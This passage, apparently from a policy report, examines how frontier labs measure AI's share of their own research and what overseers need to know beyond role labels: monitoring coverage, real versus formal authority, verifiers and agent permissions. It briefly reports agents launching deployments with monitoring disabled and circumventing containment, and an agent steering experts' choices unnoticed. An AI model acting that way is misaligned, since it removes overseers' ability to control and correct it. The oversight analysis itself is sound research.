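| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise; correct course; approve outputs |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

### Role words for tasks

The middle levels, "assists", "collaborates" and "leads", are role words, but they are easier to use because they apply to tasks instead of whole systems. People who disagree about whether AI is a "collaborator" in a company's research may still agree that it leads the monitoring of training runs. A rater could also give the AI in Project B a high level for proposing a hypothesis and a zero for the laboratory work, without deciding which matters more.

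The words are still ambiguous, because each level describes both how much AI does and how closely people direct it. If an agent writes all the code for an experiment from a one-line request and a researcher then reviews every line, the agent's share of the work fits "leads", but the definition of "assists" includes a person reviewing everything. The scale also shifts from describing mostly capability to describing mostly autonomy. Between levels 0 and 2, AI becomes more useful while people stay in charge. Between levels 3 and 5, the main change is that people become less involved.

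Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and hopes that others will find better ways to assign them, such as internal benchmarks. Its researchers say they may have missed tasks or described them wrongly. They would also need to know which tasks matter before extrapolating a meaningful trend from the ratings. AI systems might never need to write a memo summarising their results, for example, if they can share findings another way. Future systems might also make progress by methods that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

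Epoch AI's proposal does not establish how far raters would agree. The ZGCM-1 contributors often disagreed, even with separate written criteria for every task.

### Anthropic's 26%

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The first measurement uses Epoch AI's scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes the main results. As of August, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is at "collaborates" or above. Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

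IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes how Anthropic produced these figures. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of them task categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how the work gets done and how much of it involves AI, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

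Sampling records improves on brainstorming because it captures work that people and agents actually did. But written records probably omit some of what people contribute. Two researchers may decide over lunch to abandon an idea without writing it down, while an agent running experiments all afternoon produces a long record. A sample of documents could therefore overstate AI's share of the work, especially in setting research direction.

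Using one Claude model to investigate and another to rate gives some protection against mistakes, but both models may make the same ones. For example, both might accept an agent's own account of how much it did. Outsiders could catch such errors, and Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, whose duties would include monitoring these metrics.

The 26% also depends on how much weight each category gets. If all 378 had equal weight, Claude would lead about 98 of them. Weighting them by the hours people spend on them could produce a much lower figure from the same ratings, because people presumably spend less time on work that AI leads. If they were weighted by computing power, a few large training runs could dominate the total. Readers need to know the weights to interpret the 26% as a share of effort, time or importance.

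Subtracting the 26% from the 90% leaves more than 64% of Anthropic's AI R&D at level 3, "collaborates", just below the level behind the headline figure. That figure is therefore sensitive to where a rater draws the line between levels 3 and 4. If the rating model had moved a tenth of the level 3 work up to level 4, the figure would have been about 32%.

This also affects the comparison with February. The increase from under 1% to 26% is hard to explain by rating errors alone. But a kind of work can improve steadily within level 3 for months without changing the total, then add to it all at once when it reaches level 4. The jump may partly reflect many kinds of work reaching level 4 at around the same time.

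The word "leads" can also give the wrong impression to people who have not seen the scale. In ordinary English, someone who leads a project sets its direction and answers to few people, but at level 4, people make the request, supervise the work and approve the result. Campbell (2026) sensibly puts the word in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

### OpenAI's success rates

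OpenAI still describes its goals with role labels. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to the report, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

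OpenAI's measurements are more specific than its labels. In November, OpenAI published a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), with the subtitle "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
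|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. The label "research intern" doesn't reflect this difference. A manager who knew about it might let an agent monitor a training run overnight but have an engineer write the serving code.

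Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI uses Epoch AI's proposed tasks but does not report automation levels. Anthropic adopted the proposal's levels but built its own set of tasks from its records, so readers cannot compare the two companies' results task by task.

A success rate measures capability more than autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks fails at about one in five, so a company might reasonably have a person check every run. The figure does not show whether OpenAI does this, or whether an agent that notices a problem is allowed to stop the run itself.

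The success rates may also leave out the work that is hardest to judge. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Checking whether a program works is fairly easy, but finding out whether a research idea was worth pursuing may take months. If the November estimates use the same method, they are weak evidence of how well agents do tasks that require taste. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour band over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate includes many tasks that agents did not complete alone.

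Agents have probably improved since March, which could explain some of the rise, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to give them and how to describe those tasks. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person controls for length, but tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty.

OpenAI also reports that agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in mid-August, and 5.7 by November. Agents therefore accounted for 85% of the combined workdays in November. But this is a poor measure of how much of the research they did, because agents can run in parallel, repeat each other's work or spend hours on a bad idea.

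Another of OpenAI's measures probably errs in the opposite direction. The company used Epoch AI's categories to sort the text that agents produced, and high-level planning was a minimal fraction of it. That fits OpenAI's statement that people set priorities, but planning also takes fewer words than coding. An agent could write thousands of lines of code and then choose the next experiment in one sentence, which would barely change planning's share of the text.

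Even with these gains, OpenAI says humans "are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The September report gives a reason to expect this to remain true for a while. As AI takes over some tasks, the hardest ones to automate take up more of researchers' time and limit the speed of the whole process.

### METR's estimate of speed

Anthropic also let METR, which evaluates AI models, investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing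 power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

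The result depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but is very unsure. Globaia, a website that summarises the assessment, reports that most of the speed-up comes from researchers working with AI's help. In the parts of training that matter most, AI could not yet achieve anything major entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers see "signs of life".

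Outsiders can check only some of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say when they depended on redacted material. The assessment is therefore better than a company's word alone, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they cannot see.

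Press coverage made the finding sound broader than it was. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, which may be easier to speed up than work with no clear measure of success. The distinction could matter for policy because *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues, based on the assessment, that Anthropic has already passed a threshold in its own safety policy.

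### What the numbers can be compared with

| Source | What it measures | Reasonable comparison | Misleading comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | How much current AI automates each task, in its researchers' judgment | Later ratings of the same tasks | The share of one company's work that AI leads |
| Anthropic | Share of its AI R&D work at each automation level | Its own earlier shares, if the method stays the same | OpenAI's success rates |
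| OpenAI | How often agents complete tasks without help | Its own earlier rates for tasks of similar length | Anthropic's 26% |
| METR | How fast Anthropic's models improve | Anthropic's earlier rate of improvement | The share of work that AI does |

OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI has automated more of its research. Anthropic's figure is a share of sampled work, whether or not anyone gave that work to an agent. OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, presumably because they thought the agents might succeed. A company could have a success rate of 90% and still do most of its research by hand, if its researchers gave agents only a few easy tasks.

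Anthropic's 26% is too small to explain METR's doubling. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, as METR guesses, it has made research about 1.8 times as fast. Most of the gain would then have to come from work that AI does not lead.

This calculation is crude because it treats shares of work as shares of time and assumes that models improve in proportion to the work done. But it is consistent with METR's view that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping people. It also implies that someone who tracked only the "leads" figure could badly underestimate how fast a company was progressing.

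### Lines of research that AI leads throughout

Pistillo and colleagues raise a different objection to Anthropic's figures. AI can lead every task in one line of research while people still lead most tasks elsewhere, and a company-wide share can hide this. They worry about such "closed" lines because AI could keep improving AI there with little human involvement, and a flaw in one system could carry over to its successors.

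Suppose, for example, that a company has 20 lines of research, each consisting of five equal tasks: choosing the question, designing the experiment, writing the code, running it and analysing the results. AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks, which could be spread across all 20 lines or concentrated in a few.

| AI-led tasks in a line | Lines, if spread out | Lines, if concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14 |
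| One | 14 | 1 |
| Two | 6 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 5 |
| Total AI-led tasks | 26 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

Both companies would report 26%. In the first, people lead at least three tasks in every line, so they have regular chances to notice that something has gone wrong. In the second, AI leads five lines from choosing the question to doing the analysis.

The total limits how many lines can be closed. With 26 AI-led tasks, the company can have at most five closed lines, and with February's figure of under 1% it could not have had any. But the total guarantees that at least one line is closed only when it passes 80%, because up to 80 tasks can be spread out with four in each line. An overseer who has only the total therefore cannot tell whether any line has closed for most of the way from no automation to full automation.

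Closed lines would be rare if AI-led tasks were scattered at random. In this example, the chance of even one would be under 2%. The objection is therefore strong only if something makes AI-led tasks cluster.

One reason is speed. Pistillo and colleagues point out that once AI does most of a process, the remaining human steps limit how fast it can go, so each further step handed to AI brings a greater speed-up than the last. Suppose a line of research has five tasks that take a person equal time, and AI does each in a tenth of that time. Giving AI the first task makes the line about 1.2 times as fast, while giving it the last task, when it already does the other four, makes the line 2.8 times as fast as it was just before. A company that wants to speed up its research quickly would therefore have good reason to finish automating one line before starting on another.

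They also cite a recent Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful role left to people was setting the direction.

OpenAI's results give some reason to expect the opposite. If agents are good at monitoring runs and poor at writing serving code, they will probably lead the monitoring in many lines and the serving code in few, so AI-led tasks would be spread across lines according to type. But this would keep a line from closing only if it includes a task AI does badly. A line made up entirely of tasks that agents do well could close early, while the company's total was still low.

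Pistillo and colleagues recommend that companies report automation levels for each category of task, which is more detail than Anthropic's totals provide, and flag any line in which AI leads every task. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report automation levels.

Category ratings show which kinds of work AI leads, but the flag is still needed to show whether those tasks belong to the same line. In the concentrated company, AI leads five of the 20 tasks in each of four categories and six of the 20 in the fifth. The spread-out company could have the same numbers in every category.

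A company could probably publish the number of flagged lines without revealing what they were about, so the flag should be easier to disclose than the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Deciding where a line begins and ends would be harder. A company could avoid a flag by merging a closed line with a neighbouring one in which a person still wrote the code. Rating a single task 3 instead of 4 would also prevent the flag. A count of lines by how many of their tasks AI leads, like the table above, would be harder to manipulate this way, because a line with four AI-led tasks out of five would still stand out.

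Pistillo and colleagues call closed lines "effectively automated", which may be too strong. At level 4, people still supervise the work and approve its outputs, so a closed line with five tasks could include five human approvals. Whether those approvals would stop a bad experiment depends on how carefully people review the work, which an automation level does not measure.

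## What do overseers need to know that a role label leaves out?

An overseer who learns that an AI system is a "collaborator" still has to find out what the system may decide, whether the people in charge form their own judgments, how anyone would catch a false result, and what resources the system can use. Critics of role labels have made a separate argument about each gap, some stronger than others.

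### What the AI may decide

In their report on handoff, Pistillo and colleagues divide what AI companies delegate to AI agents into execution, review and decision-making. Agents take over execution when they write research code or filter training data. They take over review when they monitor other agents for harmful behaviour or check the quality of those agents' work. Decision-making consists of direction-setting and authorization, which includes approving any weakening of agent oversight.

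Companies have handed over these functions at different speeds. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic has handed over review almost as fully. On its most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Senior staff still make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

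An overseer who knows only that an AI is a "collaborator" does not know which functions it has and which the humans keep. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, a program that proposes hypotheses and a robotic system that runs a chemist's experiments are both collaborators. The program helps set the direction of the research but executes nothing, while the robotic system carries out experiments and has no part in setting the direction. Collaborators also differ in how often their work is reviewed. Chung and Hassan's rule makes both Copilot and Cursor collaborators, although Copilot's pull requests went to review far more often than Cursor's.

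A defender of labels could answer that a label doesn't need to mention who performs the most important functions, because that hardly varies at present. *rTaste* (2026), which tests how well AI agents judge research ideas, cites a METR risk assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies. The assessment found no sign that any company was leaving its research agenda or budget to them. The *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 also reports that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

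That is a fair description of 2026, but an overseer mainly wants to know when it stops being true, which may happen gradually. Anthropic reported that people still set the direction in the project where agents designed every experiment. But Pistillo and colleagues count deciding which experiments to run as part of setting the direction, so the agents had arguably taken over some of it already.

### Measuring review and decisions

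Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report several measures to governments. They focus on review and decision-making because they think measures of how much work agents do, such as the share of code written by AI, have reached their maximum or soon will.

| Function | What to measure | How a company could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Review | How many flaws escape both AI monitors and people | Plant flaws, such as code with a hidden backdoor, and count the misses |
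| | How long people take to fix a problem | Add the delays before the flag, the review and the fix |
| Direction-setting | How independently agents do research | Rate each category of task from 0 to 5; flag lines of research that AI leads throughout |
| | What agents can use without approval | Record the computing power, training runs and evaluations open to them |
| Authorization | Which decisions only people may make | List them |
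| | Whether people think for themselves | Plant flawed proposals and count how many people reject |
| | Whether agents overstep the limits | Describe every case |

The planted flaws would make the one-in-a-million figure easier to interpret. Reading fifty transcripts a week might be enough if the monitors flag almost everything that matters, but if they miss a serious problem, people could read all 100,000 flagged transcripts and still not find it.

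Other industries already test their staff with planted cases. US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors by planting failures in records of agents' work, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Those reviewers would probably do better on such a test than in their ordinary work, because people tend to be more careful when they suspect they are being tested.

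An incident at OpenAI shows why the delays matter. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A report that a human was "in the loop" within 18 minutes would have been true but would have omitted most of the delay. A burst of flags could cause much longer delays. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years, though Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a company could probably speed up in an emergency.

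### Formal and real authority

A list of the decisions reserved for people shows who has the right to decide, but not whose judgment determines the outcome. Pistillo and colleagues support this point with *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), in which economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions).

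In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed boss chooses the project, but an uninformed boss accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and the subordinate's interests are close enough to the boss's. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even though the boss could refuse every proposal.

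Suppose a research director has time to study half of an AI agent's proposals properly, and the agent is well informed about 90% of all its proposals. The agent then has real authority over 45% of the decisions. If it starts making five times as many proposals and the director has no more time, *E*, the share the director can study, falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The agent then has real authority over 81% of the decisions, with no change to anyone's permissions or role.

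In an ordinary company, accepting a well-informed subordinate's advice is often sensible. But the model applies only when the two sides' interests are similar enough, and people oversee AI agents partly because they don't know whether that is true.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested how much real authority an agent can have over experts. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analysed data with an AI coding agent and made a policy recommendation. They were evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, according to *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026).

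Each analyst made four analytical decisions and a final recommendation. Every decision had two defensible options. For example, analysts could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions also prohibited it from falsifying data and required it to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

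On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined that option, so analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time. A rate of 86% would result if the flip settled about 72% of the decisions and had no effect on the rest. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other side.

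The analysts' accounts mostly did not reveal the agent's influence. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An overseer who interviewed them or read their explanations would probably have concluded that the analysts had made the decisions themselves.

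The evidence is weaker for the final recommendation. The agent's preference shifted the analysts' choices by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The four earlier decisions may have mattered more. The agent's preferences on those decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. That analysis was exploratory, and KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

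Following the agent may also have been reasonable, since both options were defensible and an analyst with no strong preference had little reason to argue. The agent may even have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it. But only 11 people worked without AI, and they chose to do so, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

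If the agent produced better analyses, that would be a good reason to let it decide, but an overseer would still need to know that it was deciding. IT之家 also reports the researchers' warning that if many teams use the same model, its preferences could produce a false consensus.

The 86% figure does not measure how often people would approve a bad proposal, because the study gave them no bad options. A director might follow an agent's advice on which of two equally good statistical methods to use and still refuse a reckless training run. Pistillo and colleagues suggest using planted proposals, which would test this more directly.

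Feng and colleagues would probably class these analysts as at least "collaborators", since they could edit the agent's work and take over at any time. That label accurately describes the controls the analysts had, but it would have been the same if they had rejected everything the agent suggested.

### What can check the results

Suppose two AI agents work alone for a week, with the same autonomy. One returns a mathematical proof, and the other returns a claim about the cause of a disease. If the proof is in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can test it quickly and reliably, but specialists might need months of experiments to test the claim about the disease, and might still disagree.

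*Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents a principle called verifier-matched autonomy, under which a system's apparent autonomy means little until people know what verifier is available. A verifier is whatever can check a research claim. An overseer should therefore ask how reliably the verifier catches mistakes, how much each check costs and how long it takes.

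Overseers need to know how long claims wait to be checked, because later research may build on them in the meantime. If an agent produces 100 claims a day and a specialist can check one, the next day's work may rest on 99 unchecked claims. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* uses the term "closure failure" for the risk that claims appear settled before anyone has adequately verified them.

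A strong verifier can make large amounts of unsupervised work acceptable. In 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything the agents wrote. Nobody has to read it all to trust the theorem, because a machine verified the result. There would be no comparable check for a theory of economic growth produced by the same agents.

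An overseer can use a proof checker to confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it answers the intended question, and many of Aletheia's valid answers to the Erdős problems did not. A proof checker also can't show whether agents broke any rules while looking for the proof.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined whether developers release what others need to check their systems' work. Of 24 research systems, 20 came with code, but only nine came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Only nine had any reported method of checking that their results were new.

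Ding and colleagues also compared nine systems they had placed at the same autonomy level, "closed-loop". Seven mechanically re-ran their own work. An eighth had no external check, although its developers claimed that it validated its results. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system that predates LLM agents, had external validation inside the loop. An overseer who knew only the autonomy level could not have distinguished CAMEO from the others.

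*Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in an audit of 21 systems. Only four were designed to require some external operation before they could treat an output as valid.

A role label omits the verifier, and naming the research field as well would not be enough. The verifier arguably belongs to the field, and anyone who reads "AI mathematician" can guess that proof checkers exist, but most of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined do computational research and still differ in what they let others check. The sample is small, and developers may keep records that they don't publish.

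Two coders agreed more often about what developers had released than about autonomy, novelty or how systems selected their results. This gives overseers a practical reason to ask for the records first, since raters can agree more easily on whether an execution trace exists than on how autonomous a system is.

### Whether anyone understands the work

Some people think that someone at the company should understand what AI has built, even if it passes every test. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that Claude can "lead" a task, on Epoch AI's scale, without anyone understanding the work. It quotes an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

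Under one proposal, independent auditors would select important pieces of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible. The audit would resemble a thesis defence, and nobody could use AI during it. The team must deeply understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process behind it, and be familiar with the main findings and how they were analysed, though different people can understand different parts. They don't have to explain a model's inner workings any better than the rest of the industry can.

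If the team fails, it has to pause development and any release that depends on the work until it fixes the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the responsible unit's authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for leading AI companies that makes understanding a condition of continuing. Their proposal would give companies a definite point at which to stop, which an automation level doesn't provide.

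The evidence offered for comprehension audits comes from leading open-source AI projects, where code output has grown while human review comments per line have fallen. This evidence is indirect, because reviewers might comment less on better code or discuss it elsewhere. It also doesn't show that the audits would work, or that companies could afford enough of them. Auditing a sample of the work would limit the cost.

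People rely on many things they don't understand. A mathematician, for example, can reasonably trust a machine-checked proof without following every step. Understanding seems most valuable where results are hard to verify, as when deciding what an ambiguous experiment shows.

A comprehension audit could also miss deference to the agent. The analysts in Anthropic's study accurately recalled most of their decisions and could give reasons for them, so they might well have passed, although many of their reasons came from the agent.

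### What the AI can use

The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (October 2026), by Gopal Sarma and colleagues, treats an agent's autonomy level as only one determinant of how much oversight it requires. Drawing on this paper, Pistillo and colleagues set autonomy alongside an agent's affordances and permissions, meaning what it can use and what it may do without human approval. These include:

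- computing power for experiments
- access to training runs
- access to evaluation suites, the sets of tests that companies use to assess their models
- the ability to deploy further agents.

They apply this to groups of agents as well as single ones, since several agents with modest permissions might accomplish more by coordinating.

Pistillo and colleagues compare an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with an "automated AI researcher" that designs new models. The coding agent can affect how efficiently models run, while the automated researcher could influence how the next model is trained and how the company tests it. A flaw in the researcher's aims could therefore do much more damage.

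That example changes autonomy and access together, but the two can vary separately. One agent might choose its own research questions but be able to run experiments only on a single laptop. Another might ask permission for every step but be able to edit the tests used to decide whether a new model is safe to release. Most role-based classifications would give the first agent the higher label, even though the second could do more harm if a tired reviewer approved one bad request.

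Computing power may deserve particular attention. Pistillo and colleagues cite an interview with OpenAI researcher Noam Brown for the estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power of today's companies would probably make less progress than they do. An agent's computing budget therefore indicates how far it could get with a research direction of its own, good or bad.

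Some labels do indicate what a system can access. Zimmer and colleagues' "typist" writes code but never runs it, so an overseer can infer that it cannot start an experiment. But few labels are defined this concretely, and even a "research associate" could have access to one processor or ten thousand.

The critics' argument that overseers need to know an agent's computing budget and permissions is their easiest to accept, because a company can look these up without judging anyone's contribution. But permissions only record what agents are allowed to do, and agents do not always stay within them. OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and other agents have circumvented restrictions that companies put in place to contain them. An overseer therefore needs both the list of permissions and some record of what the agents actually did.

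### Attaching duties to the roles

Zhang and colleagues agree with much of this criticism but keep the labels. They complain that earlier surveys often treated human oversight as a leftover implementation detail, so they connect each role to typical failures and give people a part in most of them.

| Role | Typical failures | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Invented references; unsupported summaries | Direct all goals; verify all outputs |
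| Collaborator | Hypotheses that gain novelty at the expense of feasibility or factual grounding | Filter, ground and validate the ideas |
| Scientist | Errors that compound; unauthorized actions | Minimal co-direction |
| Evaluator | Too much leniency; poor judgment of novelty | Not specified in the role's definition |

This makes the labels more useful. A laboratory that adopts a "collaborator" can look up which mistakes to expect and plan to validate the AI's hypotheses before spending money on them. Labels often work this way outside research. A pharmacist who reads "prescription medicine" on a package learns very little about what the drug does, but knows to ask for a prescription.

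The phrase "people verify all outputs" is ambiguous because it could be a fact about a project or an instruction to the people running it. If it is a fact, a rater has to find out whether people verify the outputs before calling the system an assistant, so the label only abbreviates what the rater already knows about oversight. If it is an instruction, the rater can assign the label without checking, but an overseer who sees "assistant" learns only that someone ought to verify the outputs.

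In both cases, the duties provide most of the information. Two laboratories could use the same hypothesis generator for the same task, with one validating every hypothesis and the other none. If both call the generator a collaborator, an overseer would need the validation records to tell the laboratories apart, and would hardly need the label after seeing those records.

The duties are also vaguest for the role that probably needs them most. Zhang and colleagues warn that an AI scientist's errors can compound and that it may take unauthorized actions, yet they define the role partly by how little people direct it. "Minimal co-direction" doesn't specify who may stop an experiment, who checks the results or how much computing power the system can use. A laboratory supervising an AI scientist would have to settle those questions separately.

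## What depends on the label in safety rules, credit and disclosure?

A laboratory can adopt Zhang and colleagues' labels and ignore the attached duties without penalty. Elsewhere, the description of an AI's role already has consequences. Anthropic and OpenAI compare AI with human employees in their safety policies, California may cap some kinds of automated research, and conferences ask authors to declare what AI did in their papers. The people who choose the description usually gain or lose by it.

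### Safety thresholds that refer to a job

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the companies' own policies for models that could cause catastrophic harm. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

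In 2024, Anthropic's scaling policy had a single threshold for AI research, which a model could reach either by doing an entry-level researcher's job or by greatly speeding up progress. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split this into two thresholds, the lower of which was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect, relative to how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant".

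| Policy | Threshold | What the AI can do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.1 | Lower | All the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Secure the model against theft; argue in writing that it has dealt with the risk of misaligned goals |
| | Upper | Dramatically speed up the scaling of AI | Meet a higher security standard |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Help each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would | Meet a high security standard |
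| | Critical | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a generation's progress in a fifth of the time | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Anthropic's lower threshold is about replacing a person, while OpenAI's High threshold is about helping one. A model could therefore reach High while people direct its every step, so High measures capability more than autonomy.

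The word "fully" makes Anthropic's lower threshold hard to reach, because a junior researcher's job includes many tasks and a model that does all but one of them has not fully automated it. Once Claude writes most of the code, the job also shifts toward whatever Claude does badly, so the model has to improve just to stay equally close to the threshold. OpenAI avoids this shift by fixing its baseline at 2024.

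### Deciding whether a model has reached the threshold

To assess Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 18 employees, most of them among its heaviest users of Claude Code. According to the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), none thought the model could completely automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job, but two described it as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant limitations.

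These employees were well placed to judge, since they worked with the model every day and knew what junior colleagues do. But 18 is a small sample, and their employer would have had to do more before releasing the model if they had said yes. The wording also made "no" easy to defend, because a respondent only had to think of one thing the model could not do.

Anthropic soon found the boundary too vague to use. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. The company said it would rather meet the higher standard early than make a difficult judgment about the threshold. That seems sensible, at least when the extra safeguard is a report, but it would be much harder to do voluntarily if the safeguard were a pause.

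Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy, saying the changes were meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, covers a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review of those reports. Using outside reviewers addresses one weakness of the staff survey. Cotra's argument that Anthropic has already passed one of its thresholds relies on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, so it does not require anyone to compare Claude with an employee. But METR's estimate was very uncertain.

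OpenAI has relied more on tests. One of the tests for GPT-5, in August 2025, checked whether the model could reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's engineers. The company concluded that the model had not reached the High level for self-improvement. Such tests are easier to repeat than a survey, but someone still has to decide what score corresponds to a mid-career engineer.

Crossing a threshold can disrupt work on a model. According to OpenAI's September 2026 report, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments on August 7, after preliminary evidence suggested that the model might have "critical" abilities in cybersecurity, which the Preparedness Framework also covers. OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2% the following week. Allocation to other models rose enough to offset about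 85% of that decline.

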